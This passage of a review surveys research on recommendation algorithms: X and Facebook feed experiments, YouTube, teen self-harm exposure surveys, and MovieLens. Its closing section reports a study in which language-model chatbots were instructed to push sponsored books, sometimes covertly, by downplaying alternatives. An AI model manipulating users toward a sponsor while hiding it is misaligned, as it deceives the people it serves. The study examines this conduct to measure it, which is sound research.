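The algorithm also selected tweets that were more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24 standard deviations), and readers said its choices made them feel worse about the other side (by 0.17). Ranking political tweets by engagement therefore showed people more of what they said they did not want. This is the gap between impulse and reflection that Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes, but survey answers are an imperfect guide to reflection, since some people may enjoy a political fight and prefer not to admit it.

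Milli and colleagues then built a hypothetical feed from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's political opponents stayed about the same. A feed that followed users' stated wishes might therefore be calmer and more one-sided. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so civil posts by opponents may have been scarce. Their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally.

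*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) builds on this work by analyzing which accounts gained visibility in the same month, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning or neutral ones. The algorithmic feed also concentrated attention on fewer accounts, largely because of Musk's own account. Accounts he replied to or retweeted gained more visibility.

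*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) ran 120 test accounts for six weeks around the 2024 US election and collected 9.79 million tweets. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning media and politicians, thirty followed right-leaning ones, thirty followed a balanced mix as the baseline, and thirty followed nobody. The audit focused on posts from accounts that the user does not follow, which have no chronological baseline.

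The left-leaning and right-leaning accounts got over 50% more recommendations of leading voices from their own side than the balanced accounts did, and fewer from the other side. X showed the accounts that followed nobody more right-leaning than left-leaning voices. Among the 20 accounts it recommended to them most, right-leaning ones had 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. An experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues also found that the algorithm promoted conservative content. But Ye and colleagues did not measure how much right-leaning material was available or popular on X at the time, so their result shows what a new user would see, but not whether the tilt came from the algorithm or from what people posted and liked.

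In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked instead at posts from accounts that people followed. They recruited 715 US users in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. They correlated each user's ranking of the values with the ranking in the posts, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse.

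The posts available from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' values. This mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). When the study was repeated, the correlation for Republicans was very slightly positive (0.04).

Epstein and colleagues suspect replies are responsible. People tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with theirs. Someone who argues with a post they dislike may lead the system to show them more like it, especially because X weights replies heavily. The evidence for this loop is thin because it includes only 961 recorded actions by 149 people, and replies made up less than 7% of engagement. The researchers say an experiment is still needed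 to test it.

### Self-harm content in teenagers' feeds

Some of the most worrying evidence about TikTok and similar apps comes from surveys of teenagers. In *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content*, Bear, Soneson and colleagues (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of pupils aged 11 to 18 at 49 English schools and colleges, mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. Of the 28,797 pupils who answered the question about self-harm content, 34.5% had come across it online in the past month. The figure was 42% for girls and 24% for boys.

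Of the pupils who had seen it and said how, 66% had come across it in a feed or as a suggestion, and 7.5% had searched for it. Some gave more than one route, but 73% had only seen it without looking for it. Over half had seen it just once or twice. About 6% of all the pupils who answered had seen it "several times".

These figures are strong evidence that some teenagers see self-harm content without looking for it, but weaker evidence about the role of algorithms. The University of Oxford's *New study reveals a third of adolescents have seen self-harm content online* (2026) attributes the 66% to algorithmically suggested feeds, but pupils ticked "It appeared in my feed or was suggested while I was browsing", which would include a post by a friend they followed. The survey also has no comparison with a chronological feed, so it can't show how much algorithmic ranking added to exposure.

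The survey also let pupils decide what counted as self-harm content, which could mean a graphic image or an account of recovery. In the 2023 round, about two-thirds of pupils who had searched for such content gave potentially positive reasons, such as finding support.

The Molly Rose Foundation, a British campaigning charity, reports a similar scale of exposure from its survey of 1,897 pupils aged 13 to 17, conducted before new duties under the UK's Online Safety Act took effect. Over half reported meeting potentially high-risk content through recommendations such as TikTok's "For You" page, according to The Independent. The foundation's *Half of girls saw high-risk suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content* reports that 68% of children with low wellbeing had seen such content within a week. The foundation's follow-up, *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens’ exposure to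 harmful content?* (2026), puts weekly exposure at 34% of all teenagers and describes overall levels as barely changed almost a year after the Act took effect.

The charity infers that algorithms target vulnerable children. Bear and colleagues also found more loneliness, anxiety and depression among pupils who had seen self-harm content, but they are more cautious about the cause. The content may make children feel worse. Unhappy children may also spend longer on posts about distress, which leads the system to show them more. Or bullying may make children unhappier and also more likely to receive such posts. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

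Some people report direct harm. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, a survey of about 5,300 people, 35% said seeing or sharing self-harm content worsened their mood, and 53% said the effect depended on how they already felt. Among those with a history of self-harm, 77% said they had harmed themselves more severely as a result of seeing it. Nearly all the respondents had such a history, so the figures do not apply to teenagers in general.

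### Do feeds create filter bubbles?

The activist Eli Pariser popularized the term "filter bubble" in 2011 for the idea that personalized systems surround people with material they already agree with. The ranking is at fault only if people see less material they disagree with than they would without it.

The audits give little support to the claim that algorithms seal people off from opposing views. On Facebook, people's friendships and clicks limited their exposure to those views more than the algorithm did. On YouTube, the videos that partisan viewers chose were more partisan than the ones recommended to them. On X, participants in Milli and colleagues' study would have removed many of the posts with opposing views that the algorithm showed them.

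Ye and colleagues provide the best recent evidence for a bubble, since a few partisan follows were enough to fill their test accounts' recommendations with like-minded strangers. Earlier audits found more centrist recommendations, and Ye and colleagues suggest that X may have changed since then. The results may also differ because their accounts never replied to anyone, so X could base its recommendations only on whom they followed. Real users argue with opponents and may therefore be recommended more of them.

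Earlier evidence from Twitter was mixed. According to Ye and colleagues, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, found that ranking increased users' exposure to like-minded friends but also gave them a more diverse political mix overall. A feed can do both by replacing some posts with posts from a user's allies and others with posts from a few opponents.

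People can also narrow the range of news a recommender shows them. For *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) built a news recommender and had 102 Americans use it. Half could only vote articles up or down. The others could also see what the system had inferred about their politics and adjust it with sliders. Both groups steered the system towards less politically diverse news. The sliders made people more aware of the narrowing, and those who began with extreme articles were more likely to move to milder ones.

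To find out how opposing posts affect readers, researchers have to change people's feeds and measure how those people respond. Even an exact count of the opposing posts in each person's feed would not show the effect, which in Araújo's simulations depended on the assumed rule of opinion change.

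## Experiments that change social media feeds

Since 2020, several teams have randomly assigned thousands of real users to different feeds and compared their survey answers. Some teams worked with the platform company, which can change the ranking itself. Others worked without it, paying users to change a setting or having them install a browser extension that rearranged posts before they appeared. The experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no change in political attitudes, while those on X found some.

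### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the November 2020 US presidential election, Meta altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of users who had agreed to take part in research. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some of these users a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the usual algorithmic one.

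The chronological feed cut participants' daily use by about a fifth. Those with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent only 37% more, according to the research team's release in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*. Some of the lost time went to other apps. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports about two extra hours on TikTok and more than five on YouTube over the whole study. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but 43% less uncivil content.

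Despite this, the surveys showed no significant difference in affective polarization, political knowledge, or how far apart the two sides stood on political issues.

One possible reason is that the changes offset each other, since posts in the chronological feed were politer but also less trustworthy. One of the project's narrower experiments removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This more than halved the political news they saw and cut content from untrustworthy sources by 31%, but polarization did not change. Participants ended up knowing less about the news, because reshares had also brought them reliable reporting.

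Another experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested the echo-chamber theory directly by studying 23,377 Facebook users for three months. For the treatment group, half of those recruited, Facebook ranked lower all posts, political or not, from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. On a typical day, someone in the control group saw 267 items, including 143 from like-minded sources, while someone in the treatment group saw 255, including 92 from like-minded sources.

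Nyhan and colleagues measured eight political attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and detected no change in any of them. The study was precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. They also tested 272 effects within subgroups, such as people with little political knowledge, and detected none.

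However, the treatment was weaker than it sounds. Like-minded sources fell from 54% to 36% of what people saw. Sources with no clear leaning filled more of the gap than sources from the other side, which rose only from 21% to 28%. People also reacted more readily to the like-minded posts they still saw. Most of the posts that disappeared had nothing to do with politics, which made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. Nyhan and colleagues did not test an increase in like-minded content because it seemed unethical, and they note that an increase might polarize people more than a reduction would depolarize them.

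Meta paid for the research, but the academics had the final say over the papers and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the project's independent observer, judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta had shaped the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence, according to Iyer.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

In September 2024, five social scientists raised a more specific objection in a letter published in *Science*, as Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* recounts. During the experiment, Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The control group therefore had Facebook's ordinary algorithm for only part of the three months, and Guess and colleagues' paper did not mention this.

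Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate set of Facebook data to estimate the measures' effect in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

In the original study, the algorithmic feed had 59 untrustworthy items for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures had removed 24% of such items throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 (59/0.76), a reduction of 22% rather than 41% relative to the chronological feed. This rough estimate may overcorrect, because the drop began on election day, nearly six weeks into the experiment. It is also uncertain because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the drop.

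Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that another ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider that caveat insufficient, since the system changed during the experiment and the paper's readers had no way to know. They examined what people saw and did not measure attitudes, but their evidence limits what can be concluded from the null result. The experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually strict algorithm, so it cannot establish that Facebook's ordinary algorithm had no effect on attitudes. The problem is less serious for Nyhan and colleagues' study, where the emergency measures applied to both groups.

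### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Facebook's default feed was algorithmic, so the chronological-feed experiment could only test the effect of removing the algorithm. On X, a minority of users had chosen the chronological feed, so researchers could also test the effect of switching people to the algorithmic one.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with active US users of X, recruited through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X played no part in the study. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

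This amounts to two experiments. The first compared people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm with those who stayed on the chronological feed. The second compared people who gave up the algorithm with those who kept it. The table gives the intention-to-treat effects in standard deviations, with statistically significant ones in bold.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning the algorithm off |
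|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | **+0.14** | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | **+0.11** | +0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | **+0.08** | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | **+0.12** | +0.01 |
| All questions on policy and current news | **+0.12** | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right. For example, 41% of those who switched to the algorithm had a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning it off did not move opinions back, as the overall index barely changed, whereas a full reversal would have lowered it by 0.12. The "off" experiment had about 3,760 participants and the "on" experiment only about 1,200, so a small sample cannot explain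 this.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. They used a browser extension to collect the posts that hundreds of participants would see on each feed. The algorithmic feed showed fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological feed (11% versus 27%) and more from political activists (27% versus 22%). It also showed more conservative posts. People who switched to the algorithmic feed then became 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones.

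People who follow accounts they found through an algorithm can keep seeing those accounts' posts after they turn it off. Suppose a user whose chronological feed contains no activists switches to the algorithm and follows three she discovers there. If she later switches back, their posts will still appear in her feed, and activists tend to post a lot. Gauthier and colleagues checked for this effect by examining people's chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. The share of conservative accounts was 9 percentage points larger in the feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of those who had not. People who turned the algorithm off showed no significant change in the accounts they followed.

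The explanation is plausible but not proven. Nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers inferred the lasting effect by comparing two different groups of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but these users may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as wanting more control over what they see. Many of them had probably also used the algorithm before, since it was X's default.

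The shift to the right also seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. Ranking by engagement need not have this effect everywhere. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever gets attention. On X in 2023 that was more often conservative content, but elsewhere it could be something else.

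### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between feeds changes thousands of things at once, so even a clear effect can't be traced to particular posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of post. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed, and a language model scored every political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

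The study ran in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. For the first three days, the extension only recorded their feeds. For the next seven, it changed the feeds of the treatment groups in two parallel experiments. In one, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

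The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on the 100-point feeling thermometer than their control group did. People who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness, measured by questions inside the feed, also changed by about 5 and 4 points on a 100-point scale, but the final survey found no lasting effect on emotions. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

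Each estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be negligible or twice as large as the estimate. The evidence is stronger because the two experiments used different people and found effects of about the same size in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts are the cause. The researchers did not follow participants for longer, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted, according to the journal's release on Scimex, *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*.

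Stray and colleagues' six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X gives some idea of what happens over a longer period. It tested five rankings, most of which added or promoted constructive posts instead of only hiding hostile ones:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
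- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took positions usually associated with the other side.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value.
- **Add News** inserted articles from 95 credible news organizations with varied politics, matched to the user's interests.

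All five reduced estimated affective polarization, but only Add News (0.044 standard deviations) and the ranking that also moved toxic posts down (0.042) had statistically significant effects on their own. The overall reduction of 0.027 comes from pooling the results of all five, as the researchers had planned. People felt warmer towards the other party, but also cooler towards their own, which accounted for part of the reduction. It is debatable whether cooler feelings towards one's own side are an improvement, although trust in other people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

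Changing the feeds reduced time spent by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. A company could therefore be wrong to assume that its algorithm already maximizes viewing time, and a calmer feed would not necessarily reduce that time much. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts on X.

People shown the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. These two replaced some posts from accounts people had chosen to follow, and news can be depressing. The rankings did not significantly change well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even for people whose feeds contained extra news.

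The evidence for the effect on polarization is also fairly weak. The effect was statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, but the researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance. Even if the rankings had no effect on anything, testing ten outcomes at that threshold would produce, on average, one false positive for every two such experiments. Piccardi and colleagues' similar result makes the finding more convincing.

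### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

YouTube recommends videos while viewers are deciding what to watch next, so an experiment has to let them choose. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total.

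In the first three, participants began with a video that argued for one side. They then chose the next video from four recommendations, up to four times. Some participants got balanced recommendations, with two videos from each side. Others got slanted recommendations, with three of the four taking the same side as the video they had just watched. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

When recommendations were slanted rather than balanced, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose conservative videos 12 points more often. But nearly all the estimated effects on opinions were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the exceptions were small. In one of the minimum-wage experiments, for example, slanted recommendations made conservatives' opinions 0.03 points more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1.

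This may be because the treatment changed so little of what people saw. A difference of 12 percentage points over four choices amounts to about half a video. The videos themselves could persuade, since moderates' opinions did depend on whether the researchers had started them with a liberal or a conservative video, a difference of one whole video. The results suggest that a modest slant in recommendations has little effect in one sitting, but they don't suggest that partisan videos are harmless.

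The fourth experiment tested the stronger theory that YouTube leads people down a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos. Participants watched an assigned sequence of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. Across all four experiments, Liu and colleagues found at most minimal shifts in attitudes. They also found no rabbit hole in the recommendations they had collected from YouTube, where extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones. They do not rule out effects that build up over months or years, effects on a small number of vulnerable people, or effects of the recommendation system YouTube used before its 2019 changes.

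### Why the results differ

If Gauthier and colleagues are right about follows, much of the conflict between the Facebook and X results disappears. People who had used Facebook's algorithm for years kept the friends, pages and groups it had helped them find when Guess and colleagues switched them to a chronological feed. The null results for Facebook and for turning off X's algorithm would then be the same finding, and neither would show that the algorithm had been harmless from the start.

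This does not explain Nyhan and colleagues' result, because their treatment also pushed down posts from accounts that people had long followed. The amount of hostile content removed matters more here. Their treatment reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, while Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile political posts from feeds that had been about 10% hostile. The two studies defined hostility differently, but the difference is large. Piccardi and colleagues may have found effects in both directions because their extension demoted a hostile post no matter who had written it, so earlier follows could not bring it back.

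Platforms differ in how much political content they show. It made up 13.5% of Facebook participants' feeds in 2020, according to Scimex, compared with about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected on X. The definitions of political content differ here too, but any political effect of ranking should be easier to find on a feed with so much politics. X had also changed owners by 2023. Scimex quotes Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who warn in a commentary on Piccardi and colleagues' study that what was true of Twitter four years earlier may not be relevant to X today.

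The results also depend on which outcome is measured. The Facebook studies mainly measured whether the two sides had moved apart, while Gauthier and colleagues measured whether people had moved to the right. If liberals score −1 and conservatives +1 on some issue, and a feed moves everyone 0.1 to the right, the two groups are still 2 points apart, so a measure of polarization would show no change. Opinions about recent events are also probably easier to change than party loyalty, which many people have held since they were young. This may be why X's algorithm changed views on Ukraine in seven weeks but not partisanship.

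Sample size probably explains little of the difference between these results. Nyhan and colleagues calculated that they could detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations, so they would probably have detected an effect of 0.027, the size Stray and colleagues found. More likely, reducing like-minded content has a smaller effect than reducing hostility or adding good reporting. A direct test would apply both kinds of change on the same platform in the same year, which none of these studies did.

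### The limits of treating one user at a time

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with many millions of users. They would therefore miss the effect if ranking changes what people post, as Clementson proposes, because people with changed and unchanged feeds would both be exposed to it.

Iyer notes that people who received a chronological feed in the 2020 study still saw posts from friends whose feeds were algorithmic. The study therefore measured the effect of removing the algorithm for one person while those around them kept it, not the effect of removing it for everyone on Facebook.

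The difference could be considerable. Suppose a new ranking reduces a person's polarization by 1.5 degrees directly. Suppose also that each person's polarization changes by a fifth of the average change among the people whose posts they read, because calmer people share calmer posts. If only one person gets the new ranking, the effect is 1.5 degrees. If everyone gets it, the effect *x* has to satisfy

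x = 1.5 + 0.2x

which gives x = 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9 degrees. With a spillover of one half instead of a fifth, it would be 3 degrees. Nobody knows the real figure. Stray and colleagues expect spillovers to strengthen the effect, citing experiments in which less polarized users went on to like and share less polarizing posts. But they could also weaken it, for example if the angriest users responded to being demoted by posting more.

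Comparisons of whole communities or countries could capture such effects. Experiments in which people quit a platform avoid part of the problem, because participants also stop seeing the accounts they follow, but everyone else remains on the platform.

### How large the effects are for a society

Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in opinion of 0.12 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 55% of it. That would be hard to notice in any one person. Whether it matters for a country depends on how many people it reaches and whether it lasts.

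About 21% of US adults, or 54 to 55 million people, use X, according to figures that Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo gives in Science Media Centre Spain. In the experiment, turning on the algorithm raised the share who considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points. If the switch had the same effect on every US user of X, about 3 million people would have changed their answer, or a little over 1% of adults. This is probably too high for the direct effect, because the participants were active users and those who responded to the switch had previously chosen the other feed. But the estimate leaves out people who never open X but hear about it from journalists and politicians who do, which Laspra considers an important part of its influence. The estimate is also of opinions, not votes, and the experiment found no change in party loyalty, so it gives no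 direct reason to think that the algorithm changed the result of an election.

Piccardi and colleagues equate the effects of one week of treatment on polarization with three years or more of its long-term rise in the United States. This comparison conveys the size of the effects, but it does not mean that hostile posts caused three years of the rise, or that another week of treatment would remove three more. If the effect grew by 2 degrees every week, six months of treatment would produce a change of more than 50 degrees. Stray and colleagues found a change of only 1.5 degrees after months of a different treatment, which suggests that such effects soon level off.

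Other methods can produce larger changes than this. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which attempts to reduce polarization, such as one-off exercises, moved people by an average of 5.4 degrees. But those effects may fade, and it would be hard to get a whole country to do the exercises. A platform can change its ranking for everyone at once and keep the change in place.

All these figures are averages, so a fall of 1.5 degrees could mean that everyone became slightly less hostile, or that one person in twenty moved by 30 degrees and the rest did not move. The second case could matter much more if those few were the people most likely to threaten an opponent or join a riot. Nyhan and colleagues and Piccardi and colleagues looked for groups that responded more strongly and found none, but they could compare groups only by traits they had measured, such as age, party or political knowledge.

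## Experiments on what people watch, buy and spend time on

Most recommendations concern films, products and videos rather than politics. Researchers can observe their effects directly by counting how many people watched a film, chose a book or stayed up late. It is harder to tell whether people chose badly, because there is no correct film to compare their choice with.

### Predicted ratings

Some sites show users a predicted rating for an item, such as 4.5 stars, based on how much they are expected to like it. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, showed that this number acts as an anchor, pulling users' own ratings towards it (recounted in *You Know What You Will Like*, 2026). In a 2018 study by the same group, people saw randomly assigned ratings for songs, and these ratings changed how much they were willing to pay.

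Anchoring can hide a recommendation system's mistakes. If the system predicts 4.5 stars for a film that a viewer would otherwise have rated 3.5, and the prediction pulls her rating up to 4, the error looks half as large as it is. The system then learns from the inflated rating. She may also be adjusting her rating toward a prediction less accurate than her own, since *You Know What You Will Like* finds that people predict their own ratings better than recommendation systems do.

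A generous rating does the viewer little harm, and she may even enjoy the film more because she expects to like it. A buyer who pays extra for a song because of a random number is more clearly worse off, since she gets nothing for the extra money.

### What a recommendation adds

People may watch a recommended film because the recommendation reminded them that the film exists, or because they take the recommendation as evidence that they would enjoy it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, distinguished between these explanations using MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not stream them.

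For each of 1,006 users, researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly divided them into three groups of 250 with similar predicted ratings. For six months, the site recommended films only from the first group. It also surveyed users about films from the first and second groups, showing each film's title and poster but not its predicted rating. It neither recommended films from the third group nor asked about them.

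Among the films that the site recommended or asked about, and their matched counterparts, users watched about 1.2% of those in the untouched group, 1.4% of those that only the surveys mentioned, and roughly 3% of those in the recommendation group. Most of the effect therefore came from the recommendation itself. By a looser measure, which counted every film a user rated, a mention alone added 1.1 percentage points, nearly as much as the 1.3 points that recommendation added. But that measure probably exaggerates the effect of a mention, because the surveys also prompted people to rate films they had seen long before.

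Recommendations also raised the chance that a user would open a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%, while merely mentioning a film made no difference. On average, recommendations did not bring users' expectations closer to the site's predictions. The gap shrank only when users were very unsure about a film, and even at the highest level of uncertainty it shrank by only about a twentieth of a star.

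This small shift resembles anchoring, but users may simply be learning from the predictions. MovieLens sells nothing and has no reason to inflate its predictions, so it makes sense for an unsure user to give them some weight. On a commercial site, the same trust could help the company sell whatever earns it the most money.

### Variety and viewing time

Recommendations can make people's choices more or less varied, and the effect on each individual can differ from the effect on the whole population. Suppose 100 people all listen to the same ten hits, each from a different genre. A recommendation system then switches each person to ten songs from a single obscure genre, different for each person. Each individual now hears one genre instead of ten, but the population as a whole hears 100 instead of ten.

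Field experiments have found different effects on variety depending on how the recommender system works, according to a literature review in Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. In their own experiment, a small change altered both what people saw and how long they watched.

In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users ran a campaign against late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling people to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week, until each user had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

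The campaign backfired, raising late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. These are intention-to-treat effects, and only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Among people who received one because of the campaign, late-night use rose by an estimated 93%. Eight weeks after the campaign, the treatment group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

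Luo and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. The system had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that they liked them. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the system adjusted their feeds. In the following eight weeks, games took up a 3.9% larger share of the treatment group's recommendations than of the control group's, while the share for books fell by 2.4% and for current affairs by 1.3%. These are relative changes, and the overall mix of videos changed only slightly. Games, for example, went from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%.

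Categories that often appeared alongside celebrity videos gained the most, which supports the explanation. However, the share of celebrity videos themselves rose by only 0.6%, much less than the share of games. People may also have stayed up later for some other reason, and then seen more games because the platform shows more of them at night. The effect is surprisingly large for a change to at most one of the roughly 400 videos a user receives in a day, so it needs replication.

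Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or well-being. They found that users became more likely to watch the videos the system recommended, and they interpret this as a better match with users' tastes. It could equally mean that the feed had become harder to stop watching. Kleinberg and colleagues' model separates these two possibilities, calling the first quality and the second moreishness.

### Impulse and self-control

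*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) compared two of Facebook's algorithms. The News Feed learns largely from quick reactions to posts, while "People You May Know" learns from the slower decision of whom to befriend. In the United States, the News Feed was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, but the researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that quick reactions caused the bias. In a laboratory experiment in the same study, algorithms trained on more automatic choices were more biased, which supports that explanation more directly.

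The best-known experiment on time use is *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song. They let some people set limits on their own future screen time, which substantially reduced their social media use. This suggests that people otherwise use social media more than they plan to. The researchers also paid some people to cut down temporarily. These people kept using social media less after the payments ended, so the use seems to be partly a habit. Using a model based on these results, the researchers attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems.

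That estimate assumes that people's plans reflect what they really want. This is reasonable for someone who keeps missing sleep, but less so for someone who makes a strict plan at breakfast and sensibly decides to relax that evening. The estimate also covers everything that makes social media tempting, including messages from friends, so it does not measure how much of the problem recommendation systems cause.

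### Chatbots that promote products

A chatbot can recommend a product and argue for it in the same message. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested the effect of this on 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading language models. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

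The table shows the results for the five versions. Detection is the percentage of the books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion were scored as zero. The last column shows how many fewer people wanted to keep their book rather than take a dollar after learning which books were sponsored.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection | Fall in share keeping the book (percentage points) |
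|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | 1.2 (not significant) |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | 3.2 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | **61.2%** | 17.9% | about 5 |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 5.0 |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about 5 |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people had a large effect, which was similar for all five models. Only 22% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot, and 15% of those who talked to the covert one, reported noticing any bias.

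The persuasive chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them briefly and flatly. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims. The researchers did not control when the chatbots used each tactic, so these associations do not prove that presenting the alternatives less favorably caused the choices.

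The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Disclosure may still help, because the study was designed to detect differences of about 10 points and could easily have missed a smaller one. The researchers also ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. Still, most people chose a sponsored book even after a clear warning.

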